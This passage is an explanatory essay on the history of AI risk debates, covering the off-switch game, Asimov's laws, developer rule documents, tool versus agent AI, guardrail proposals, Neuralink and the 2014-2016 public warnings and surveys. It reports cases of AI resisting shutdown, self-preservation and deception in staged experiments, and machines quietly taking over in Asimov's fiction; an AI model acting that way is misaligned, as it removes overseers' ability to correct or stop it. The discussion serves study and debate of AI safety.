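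A more serious limitation is that, in the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and decide for itself. A superintelligence could learn a great deal about people from what they have written. The game describes how a robot with the right kind of doubt would behave, but not how to put that doubt into a neural network.

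*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says experiments have shown that AI agents can deceive people and act to preserve themselves, at least when researchers stage the right situation. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. For now, a company that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down, although this would become harder if hospitals and banks depended on the model. An open-weight model has no central switch, because people run their own copies.

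### Giving it rules

The best-known rules for machines come from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, which set out three laws for robots. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other laws. The laws are appealing because they are short, anyone can understand them, and their ranking determines which one takes priority when they conflict.

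Asimov got many of his plots from the ways his laws of robotics misfire. In *Runaround*, two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. The robot is expensive, so its makers have strengthened its third law, which tells it to protect itself. The weak order can't overcome the danger, and the robot circles the selenium pool while the men's protection from the heat runs down. One of them breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, so that the first law overrides everything else. In *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), machines that manage the world economy take the first law to mean that they must protect humanity by running its affairs, and they quietly take over.

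The phrase about inaction causes much of the trouble. A robot that must prevent harm has a reason to interfere with anyone who smokes or climbs mountains. If it expects people to come to harm while it is off, it also has a reason to refuse an order to shut down, because the first law outranks the second.

Short rules also depend on words like "harm", which are hard to define. A surgeon, for example, injures a patient to save her life. Bengio and colleagues think it is impossible to formally state the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every possible case. They compare the problem to writing laws without loopholes. People work hard to find loopholes when they stand to gain, and a more capable AI would be better at finding them. Even a perfect set of rules might not be enough, because an AI can learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and testing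 but different behaviour in use.

Developers have responded by writing much longer documents. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. Like Asimov's laws, both rank some considerations above others and prohibit a few things outright, such as helping people make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's ranking is mostly about whose instructions prevail. The company's own rules come first, then those of businesses that build on the model, then the user's. In the 2026 version of its constitution, which is as long as a short book, Anthropic explains the reasons for its instructions and generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules.

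The documents differ most from Asimov's laws on self-preservation, which he made a duty, though the lowest one. OpenAI's document tells models not to pursue self-preservation or avoid shutdown as a goal. Anthropic's asks its models not to undermine human oversight, and for now ranks this above their other ethical judgements. A model therefore shouldn't resist correction even when it believes that resisting would do good. Anthropic's absolute prohibitions also limit only the model's own actions. They don't require it to prevent the same harms everywhere, which removes most of the problem with inaction.

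The other big difference is how the rules take effect. Asimov's robots had the laws built into their brains and could not knowingly break them. A developer uses its document to train a model, which makes the model more likely to behave as described but doesn't guarantee it. If the developer releases the weights, someone else can train the behaviour out. Longer documents improve on Asimov's three laws because they can cover awkward cases and state that the list is incomplete. But a private company still writes the rules and can change them when it likes.

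### Keeping it a tool

Holden Karnofsky made the most substantial argument for keeping AI a tool. He had co-founded GiveWell, which advises donors on where to give, and people kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained at length why he would not recommend it. One of his main objections was that the institute had neglected tool AI, meaning an AI that answers questions or gives advice but does not act on its own.

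His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can. It scores the possible routes and shows the best one. The driver can then take that route, change the settings or ignore it, and tricking anyone would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky said that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so he thought they could build an AGI that never carried out its plans. This differs from confining a dangerous AI and asking it questions, because a tool would have no desire to get out.

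He thought this was much safer than the institute's plan to build an AI with provably friendly goals. He put that plan's chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. Researchers could inspect a tool AGI's reasoning and test their ideas before letting any machine act on them.

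Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's theory of friendliness, since using it would slow them down. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This works as a criticism of the institute, but if someone has to prevent everyone else from building agents, tool AI needs the same worldwide enforcement as Joy's relinquishment.

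The institute's director, Muehlhauser, read a draft and accepted that the institute had not written a clear answer to the point about tools. Yudkowsky then wrote a long reply, which argued that "just show me the plan" is simple only in English. Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, and an AGI couldn't check every possible plan, so it would need clever methods for deciding which plans to consider. It would also need a model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants, and a way to explain its answer. Each of these could go wrong, and getting them right would take the same skills as building a friendly agent.

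The explanation is a problem even if the tool is honest. Suppose it recommends a DNA sequence that will make a protein to cure cancer. No human can confirm this by reading the sequence, so the user has to take it on trust. The designers might tell the tool to prefer plans that people can understand and predictions that come true. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader to show how this could fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool does nothing except display a message that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

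Yudkowsky also denied that most software works like Google Maps. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. He had the stronger argument about how hard it would be to build a safe tool. But he did not show that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent, and a person who reads a bad plan has at least some chance to reject it.

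Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, developed the point about trading programs into a general argument that tools will lose out to agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he observed that a person who must approve each action limits the speed of the whole system. If that person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, infinitely fast software would only double the firm's speed. A competitor that removed the person could go far faster. People may eventually also make the results worse. In chess matches between teams that each paired humans with computers, the human partner at first improved the computer's play. From about 2007, by Branwen's account, human errors, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games.

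Customers also want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would usually be happy for the car to drive itself. Branwen expected law and fear of accidents to slow the change, but thought the pressure would never go away.

He then argued that agents would be more intelligent as well as faster. A program that can choose which data to study, when to run an experiment and how long to think will learn more from the same resources than one that receives a fixed set of examples. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. The short post *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan might recommend turning itself into an agent, since the AI is its owner's most useful resource.

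The economic argument is stronger than the one about intelligence. The best possible agent can match any tool, but developers may not know how to train it, and the extra ability may not be worth the danger. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is closer to training a tool than training an agent. But Branwen saw a warning in GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained this way, because it could imitate agents convincingly. A system trained only to predict what people write also learns to predict what they would do to get what they want.

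By 2016 Karnofsky had come to advocate work on AI risk and was directing grants toward it at the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had expected AI experts to have good reasons for ignoring the institute, and had thought the distinction between tools and agents might be one of them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people in the field, he found that most had little interest in AI risk and no particular argument against it. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

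The longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives social and technical reasons why he lost confidence in tools. The social reason was that he saw no AI researcher use his argument when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. This is weak evidence, since he had just discovered that researchers had hardly thought about the subject. The technical reasons were better. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect, and he had counted on being able to inspect them. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

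Both positions proved partly right. The first general-purpose AI systems to reach hundreds of millions of people were chatbots, which answered questions and left people to act, much as Karnofsky had expected. In 2025 companies began selling agents in earnest, including OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser, and Anthropic's Claude Code, which wrote and ran software. By 2026 such products were common. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says agents spread because they made business sense and users wanted them, as Branwen had predicted.

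Turning a tool into an agent proved fairly easy. A developer writes a program that runs the command the model suggests and feeds the result back to the model for the next suggestion. Training makes the agent work better, but the basic change is the one Karnofsky described, from displaying the best action to executing it. He thought programmers could leave out execution because it was a separate step, but that separation also lets anyone who has a tool add execution, including anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

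Despite this, Bengio and colleagues propose a way to keep AI a tool. Karnofsky expected most software to be a tool by default, but they think developers will have to work to keep agency out. Their "Scientist AI" would combine a model of the world, which generates theories to explain the data, with a second part that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its training would reward accurate explanation and never depend on the effects of its answers on the world. It would learn to explain human behaviour, including lying, without learning to imitate it.

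Bengio and colleagues also address the problem behind the example of the patient, that predictions can change what people do. A forecast that a candidate will lose an election may help to defeat her. The Scientist AI could instead predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence, which would remove any benefit from choosing an answer for its effects. They argue that more computing power would make such a system safer by bringing it closer to the single best answer that its training aims at. They contrast this with evidence that current systems can become more deceptive when developers train them with more of it.

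The system could help scientists with research, including on how to build a safe superintelligence. It could also act as a guardrail for agents, by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if it was too high. This use allows for companies building agents anyway, so it is the part of the plan best suited to the market that Branwen described. The limit on risk would have to be very low, because an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a 0.1% chance of causing harm, will cause harm once a day on average. Somebody also has to define harm for the guardrail, which is the same problem that Asimov's first law has.

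The 2025 proposal is a research plan, so it can't show that a Scientist AI would be as useful as an agent. If it is less useful, companies facing competition would have a reason not to use it. But a Scientist AI used as a guardrail would slow an agent down much less than a human supervisor would, and a government could require one without banning agents. That makes it a more realistic remedy than asking everyone to build only tools.

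### Merging with it

Elon Musk, already prominent for warning about AI, launched the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019), the company's express mission was to get ahead of superhuman intelligence. Musk had tried to persuade people not to build such an AI and decided nobody was listening. In Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, based on interviews in 2017, he said he feared that either an AI would go out of control or a small group would monopolize its power.

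Musk hoped that merging would help with both. People already use phones and computers as extensions of their minds, but typing or speaking to them is slow. He argued that with a fast enough connection, an AI could become part of the person using it, so that people would share in its intelligence and not be left behind. If millions had the implant, the power would belong to all of them.

The usual objection is that the implants will arrive too late. Surgeons have to test them on people over many years, while developers can release a new AI model every few months. Musk told Wait But Why that he had ruled out genetic engineering as too slow, because a human takes twenty years to grow up. He expected people with no disability to be able to use brain implants in about 8 to 10 years, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked for disabled people. The technologist Ramez Naam thought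 it might take 50 years before people began to get them for reasons other than disability.

Others doubted that anyone knew how to do it. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy* said there was only a speculative path from the crude brain recording of the day to the device Musk imagined. It also reported Facebook's claim that the company would have a cap within two years that could send 100 words a minute from a person's brain. Facebook gave up on the cap in 2021.

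Neuralink also missed its own dates. In April 2017, Fortune's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2017) reported that the company aimed to bring a product to market in about four years. In 2019 Musk planned to put implants in people in 2020, but the first patient received one in January 2024. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) counts 21 participants worldwide by January 2026 and notes that, as of late October, no regulator had approved any of the company's devices. Fox News' *Elon Musk shares plan to mass-produce brain implants for paralysis, neurological disease* reports that at the end of 2025 Musk announced "high-volume" production for 2026. Musk's estimate of 8 to 10 years runs out in 2027.

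The implants have greatly helped participants with paralysis, who can now control computers by thought. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute. According to Neuralink, several reach 8 to 10 bits per second, the rate an able-bodied person achieves with a mouse. But that rate is no improvement for someone who can already use a mouse, and the case for merging with AI depends on an enormous improvement.

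In late 2026 one participant began using his implant to give instructions to an agent, which then carried out tasks on a computer. The agent was based on Grok, an AI model from another of Musk's companies. Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes this as a prototype tested with a single person and notes that Neuralink had not published detailed figures on its speed or reliability. It may be life-changing for a man who has lost his speech, but he is still giving orders to a separate machine, as other users do through a keyboard.

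A faster connection would not change this by itself, because the brain would still think at its usual speed. Branwen's point about the slowest step applies here too. If the AI waits for its human half, a rival AI with no human half will outpace it, and if it doesn't wait, the human is no longer in charge. The implant could also be attacked. Wait But Why, which was enthusiastic about the technology, warned that a hacker might use a brain interface to change someone's thoughts or vote without the person knowing. The company that makes the implant would have the same opportunity, so the device could concentrate power even though it was meant to spread it.

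## The warnings of 2014 to 2016 and the replies to them

Between May 2014 and January 2015, Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates each told the public that superintelligent machines might be dangerous. None of them had done research in AI. Several AI researchers told the public to relax, mostly because they thought such machines were centuries away. People remember both sides mainly for their comparisons, of building AI to summoning a demon and of worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, although some speakers also gave reasons.

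### What the warnings said

The Independent published the first and most fully argued warning in May 2014, while cinemas were showing *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine. The article had four authors, but its headline named only the most famous, Stephen Hawking. Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists, and only Stuart Russell worked on AI.

They argued that no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged into something that computes better than a human brain. Such a machine could repeatedly improve its own design, as Good had said in 1965. It might then outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They thought that people would not simply wait if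 aliens sent a message saying they would arrive in a few decades, but that the world was doing roughly that with AI.

This is a good argument that superintelligence is possible. It does not explain why a machine able to manipulate leaders would do so, a question Bostrom answered at length in *Superintelligence* later that year. The comparison with aliens also assumes that they will certainly arrive within decades, which critics later disputed. The four complained that hardly anyone studied the problem outside a few nonprofit institutes they named. They had ties to two of these. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014), and Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The newspaper's notes on the four mentioned neither connection. Readers should have been told about both, though the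 complaint could still be true.

Musk gave much less explanation. In early August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces a second tweet, in which he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" (a small program that starts up a larger one) for digital superintelligence. He added that this was "increasingly probable", but did not say how probable or why.

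In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we are summoning the demon". According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he was thinking of stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is wrongly sure he can control the demon. The comparison illustrates overconfidence, but gives no reason to believe that AI developers are overconfident. Musk proposed regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international. He had also invested in the AI company Vicarious, and said he wanted to keep an eye on the field.

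A tweet has little room for an argument, so it is reasonable to refer readers to a long book instead. But some of the coverage relied on Musk's reputation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* granted that such remarks were easy to dismiss as overdramatic, but gave his prominence as an inventor as a reason not to. Building rockets shows that someone can judge difficult engineering projects, but it is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

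Hawking made his best-known remark in December 2014, while talking to the BBC about the new software that helped him speak, which used a simple form of AI. He said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted his reason, which was that such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, and humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", couldn't compete. This is Good's loop again, and it explains how machines might overtake people. To predict extinction, Hawking also needed a claim about the machines' goals, because a species can survive being overtaken. Humans overtook the other apes long ago, and some of those apes are still here, although they now depend on our goodwill.

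For balance, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades and was betting that it would do good, but he said nobody could know whether it would help us, ignore us or "conceivably" destroy us. He therefore accepted the possibility Hawking warned about, and differed mainly over how likely it was.

Gates added his own warning in January 2015, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he wrote, in a reply that Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* printed in full. He expected machines to take over many jobs first and become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later, but he gave no reasons for this timetable. He said he agreed with Musk and some others, and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

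Gates cited Musk, Musk cited Bostrom, and Hawking repeated Good's argument, so the three endorsements lead back to the same few texts and offer less independent support than they seem to. Gates also did not speak for Microsoft, his old company. According to The Week's *Bill Gates*, Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher there, had said a few days earlier that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks.

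### A letter for both sides

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter about AI research. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre CSER, counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. They included the three founders of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. More than 11,000 people have now signed.

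Some news reports treated the Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), as another warning, but its wording is mild. The signatories said that AI could bring enormous benefits and that researchers should also work on avoiding its "potential pitfalls". The strongest sentence is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence".

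This allowed people who disagreed about much else to sign. Yudkowsky signed, as did Goertzel, who had mocked the "Scary Idea". Musk, Hawking and Horvitz signed too, along with two of the best-known sceptics, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI. A signature is therefore no evidence that the person feared extinction. But the signatures do show that many leading researchers thought control was a proper subject for research, at a time when critics were calling the worry a waste of time. Soon afterwards Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants.

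### Killer robots and Mars

Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a post on an economics blog, complained about Musk, Hawking and Gates that "None of them are AI researchers." It then quoted AI researchers, starting with Etzioni, who thought the popular fear confused intelligence with autonomy, since a program can be very good at solving problems without having any aims of its own. His argument is close to Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, and it has the same weakness, because companies went on to build agents.

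Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most famous reply. He had previously taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. A Martian colony might be crowded and polluted hundreds of years from now, he argued, but nobody could do anything useful about that today. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, but admitted he didn't know. At a conference in March 2016, he said he had no objection to committees studying the danger but did not want to be on one (Fortune, 2016).

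Ng's evidence was that translation programs had processed nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. The first conclusion still looks right, because today's language models also need far more text than a person does. But they translate well anyway, so a machine that learns inefficiently can become very good if its makers can afford enough data and computing power.

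He also said that few people he talked to thought AI was on a path to consciousness, but the main arguments for the risk don't depend on AI becoming conscious. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, bankrupts its owner without being conscious. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already addressed this misunderstanding, explaining that the concern was a machine that kills people as a side effect of something else, not one that suddenly "wakes up" and wants to kill them.

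The comparison with Mars depends on the problem arriving slowly. Colonists could watch their population grow and respond in time, but a hard takeoff would leave little time to do so. Russell later suggested that a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made the most detailed case against worrying. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he described what the machines of the time could not do. A deep learning program could pick out pictures of cats but could not tell that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander. It could not explain how it recognised a cat or work out what would follow if a fact were false, and it had no goals. A Roomba could find its way around a house but did not distinguish people from other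 obstacles.

Brooks did not expect faster computers to fix this. Aircraft had been flying for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch like a bird, and they did it by working out the mathematics of stalling, with computers only as an aid. He thought a malevolent AI would need to understand the world directly, understand people deeply, and have dexterous hands or other tools, and that this would most likely take centuries. He wrote that if we were "spectacularly lucky", AI would have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years.

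Brooks described the machines of 2014 accurately, but his forecast looks much too slow. Chatbots can now explain how cats differ from salamanders and discuss what would follow if a fact were false, whether or not this counts as understanding. Developers achieved this partly with new network designs, but also with far more data and computing power, which Brooks had expected to do little by themselves. Robotics has advanced more slowly, so his point about hands has held up better.

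In his post, Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. It found no difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts, and many of the forecasters had expected human-level AI to arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing. Brooks concluded, "No one knows, they just guess," but that would make his own estimate of centuries a guess too.

### The Luddite Award

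The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, mocked the warnings. It gave an annual Luddite Award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, to shame people it considered enemies of innovation. The nominees included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, among them Musk and Hawking (ITIF, 2015). A second nomination, for advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons, also included Hawking.

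The alarmists won with 27% of a public vote, according to ITIF (2016). The result is almost no evidence of public opinion, because ITIF picked all ten nominees, anyone interested could vote, and the announcement did not say how many people had. Nearly three-quarters of the voters chose other nominees, which included the states that had banned red light cameras.

ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, made a more serious argument than the award suggests. He said that talk of doomsday frightens policymakers and the public, which erodes support for AI research and delays its benefits. He also conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that hardly anyone spent as much on AI as Musk. But his argument doesn't show that the warnings were false, since a true warning can also reduce funding. ACM Ubiquity, a blog of the main American computing society, published *Spike those “Luddite”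 Awards*, which objected to the awards' premise that all innovation is good.

The fear about funding proved unfounded. Investment in AI grew enormously over the next ten years, and some of it came from people alarmed by AI. Musk, for example, had helped found OpenAI ten days before ITIF announced its nominees.

### Can a distant danger wait?

Ng and Brooks both argued that dangerous AI was very unlikely to arrive soon, and that there was nothing useful to do about it yet.

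In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposed as a rule of risk management that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was criticising a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that had called talk of existential risk fearmongering, but the rule applies equally to the dismissals of 2014.

Price suggested 1 in 10 million as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. He based the figure on airline safety. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. If three of those end in serious accidents, the risk per flight is about 1 in 12 million, which he rounded.

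Suppose that in 2014 Brooks had been 99% sure that no dangerous AI would arrive within 50 years, and that such an AI, if it did arrive, would have a one in ten chance of causing extinction. The risk would then be 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Price's limit. To get below the limit, Brooks would have had to be more than 99.9999% sure. The study he cited is a good reason to think that nobody can be that sure of a forecast about AI.

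The rule is less helpful for deciding what to do next. Price mentioned that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, which carried about seven people. To match that in expected deaths, a technology that could kill eight billion people would need a risk of about 1 in 114 trillion. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome could demand attention for it. The precautions may be dangerous too. A world authority strong enough to stop all AI research might become the permanent tyranny that Bostrom counted as an existential risk, and Price's rule would then apply to that as well.

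So the rule supports studying the risk much better than it supports drastic measures, because study requires far fewer resources. The signatories of the 2015 letter wanted roughly that kind of study. Price was not neutral, since he had signed the letter and had been academic director of the Cambridge centre that promoted it.

Price's rule does not answer the second part, because a disaster can be certain and still too far off to work on. The World Economic Forum article did address it. The article predicted that human-level AI would come later than most AI scientists expected, and probably not within two decades. It argued for starting anyway because making such AI safe would, in its view, take several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change. If the work takes 40 years, it should have started in 2010 if the machines arrive in 2050, but it can wait until 2260 if they arrive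 in 2300. Nobody knows the date, so the decision about when to start depends mostly on how seriously one takes the chance that they arrive early.

Ng was partly right that early work is hard to do well. Much of it concerned designs that never became the leading approach, such as an AI with a proof of its own friendliness. But researchers did make some progress without having the machines to study, as Russell's group did in 2016 with the off-switch game.

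### Eighty fellows and one question

Etzioni tried to settle what experts thought by surveying them, and reported the results in September 2016 in an MIT Technology Review article, *No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. According to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that collects such forecasts, the AAAI had sent an anonymous survey on his behalf that March to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for their long records of important work in AI. The survey consisted of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

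Eighty of the fellows surveyed (41%) replied. None expected superintelligence within the next 10 years. Six (7.5%) expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) in more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) never. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that definition, 92.5% of those who replied did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future, and he presented this as evidence that few experts thought AI was a threat.

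Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he objected to being counted as unworried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, but not whether it would be dangerous. A person can expect something in 30 years and be very worried about it, as many people are about climate change. They said the same figures would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

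Bostrom's book had cited a survey, and Etzioni thought his own results contradicted it. Dafoe and Russell found the two consistent. More than half of the leading researchers in Bostrom's survey had also thought it would take more than 25 years for human-level AI to become as likely as not. Bostrom thought even those dates were probably too early. Unlike Etzioni, he had also asked about the consequences. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the overall effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

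Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's question, but the survey they preferred also has problems. Bostrom and his co-author wrote to the 100 most cited AI researchers, and only 29 replied. The 15% figure also combines two answers, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad", and only the second means an existential catastrophe. A researcher who expected mass unemployment could have chosen the first.

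Etzioni's own numbers are also uncertain because most of the fellows did not reply. The share who expected superintelligence within 25 years could be as low as 3%, if none of the 113 fellows who didn't reply expected it, or as high as 62%, if all of them did. The real figure is probably much nearer the lower end, but the survey can't establish that. His longest category was also too broad, because it would include both a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 and one who expected it in 3000.

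Dafoe and Russell also warned about experts who say that something can't be done. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But this is only one case, and they chose it because the expert was wrong. Experts have also been too optimistic, like the physicist who promised uranium-powered cars in 1940.

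In a November 2016 reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that people should judge claims about AI risk by data, and that his survey had supplied some. The fellows had unanimously predicted that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years, and it had not arrived by the end of March 2026, though the survey's 25-year period runs until 2041.

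### How the warnings spread

Several researchers have used newspapers, government documents and Twitter to study how the fear became popular. The broadest of these studies, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), covers 30 years of the *New York Times*. The newspaper's discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009, five years before the celebrity warnings, and had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about loss of control had grown in the years before the study, as had worries about ethics and jobs and hopes for medicine and education.

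Horvitz, who had disagreed with the warnings, is the second author, but counting articles leaves limited room for his opinions to affect the results. A bigger limitation is that one newspaper shows what its journalists and their sources talked about, but is only weak evidence of what the public thought.

*The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) examined Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. It drew on the theory of the social amplification of risk, which holds that people learn about most dangers from others, who can make a danger seem larger or smaller. Neri and Cozman found that the risks people associated with AI were mostly existential, and that this perception became popular after the last quarter of 2014. No AI disaster had occurred to explain the change, and they attributed it to experts who took public positions.

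The timing fits Musk's October 2014 remark comparing AI development to summoning a demon, and Hawking's interview that December, but this does not prove that they were the cause. Bostrom's book had come out that summer and may also have contributed. People who post about AI on Twitter are not typical of the public. It also matters who counts as an expert, since Musk and Hawking are known for their expertise in fields other than AI.

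In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), the sociologist of technology Vassilis Galanos compiled a chronology of public statements about AI from 2014 to 2018 and traced their effect on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos called the famous commentators "expanding experts", people who extend the authority they earned in one field to another. Galanos found that they had shaped the view of AI as an existential threat and that their statements had affected government documents, while AI experts were largely absent from the debate. Galanos recommended bringing AI experts into policymaking.

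We can tell from a chronology that an official document repeated Hawking's warning, but it is much harder to tell whether the government would have acted differently without the warning. The absence of AI experts is also easy to overstate. Russell helped write the article that opened the debate, and leading researchers signed the 2015 letter and argued publicly against Musk, though they attracted less attention than he did.

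People who knew more about AI were not necessarily more cheerful about it. Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) compared general Twitter users who posted about AI with experts who did, and found that both groups were optimistic overall but the experts were more negative. That could reflect disappointment with the technology as well as fear of it, so it doesn't show that the experts agreed with Hawking.

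### Did it matter that they were not AI researchers?

In May 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, which disproved the claim that only outsiders were worried. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them, did not sign.

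The experts still disagreed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of existential catastrophe from AI with LeCun's estimate of effectively zero. In a survey of AI researchers covered in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of those who answered gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Thomas Dietterich, who had signed the 2015 letter as president of the AAAI, objected that asking the question this way promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. Asking it this way might raise the estimates somewhat, but Price's limit is 1 in 10 million, so the true figure could be thousands of times lower than 5% and still exceed it.

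Hinton's change of mind suggests that expertise added evidence about timing to the earlier warnings. He said in 2023 that he had expected machines more intelligent than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did because of what the new language models could do. He had long known the arguments that Hawking and Musk repeated. The new evidence changed his view of how soon such machines might arrive, and Ng and Brooks had also based their case on timing. Nobody had that evidence in 2014, so Musk's "increasingly probable" was a guess, though experts such as Hinton later came to share it. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos still criticised Hawking and Musk for popularising doomsday with "little to no AI programming knowledge", but gave Hinton a major part in the story.

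Since the people giving the warnings lacked expertise, a reader in 2015 had no reason to believe in the danger just because someone like Gates did. The arguments could still be right, since most of them came from people who had studied the question, and anyone could check the reasoning. AI researchers' authority was also limited. They knew what their programs could do that year, but the study Brooks cited found that they had no advantage in forecasting, and how large a risk humanity should accept is not a technical question.

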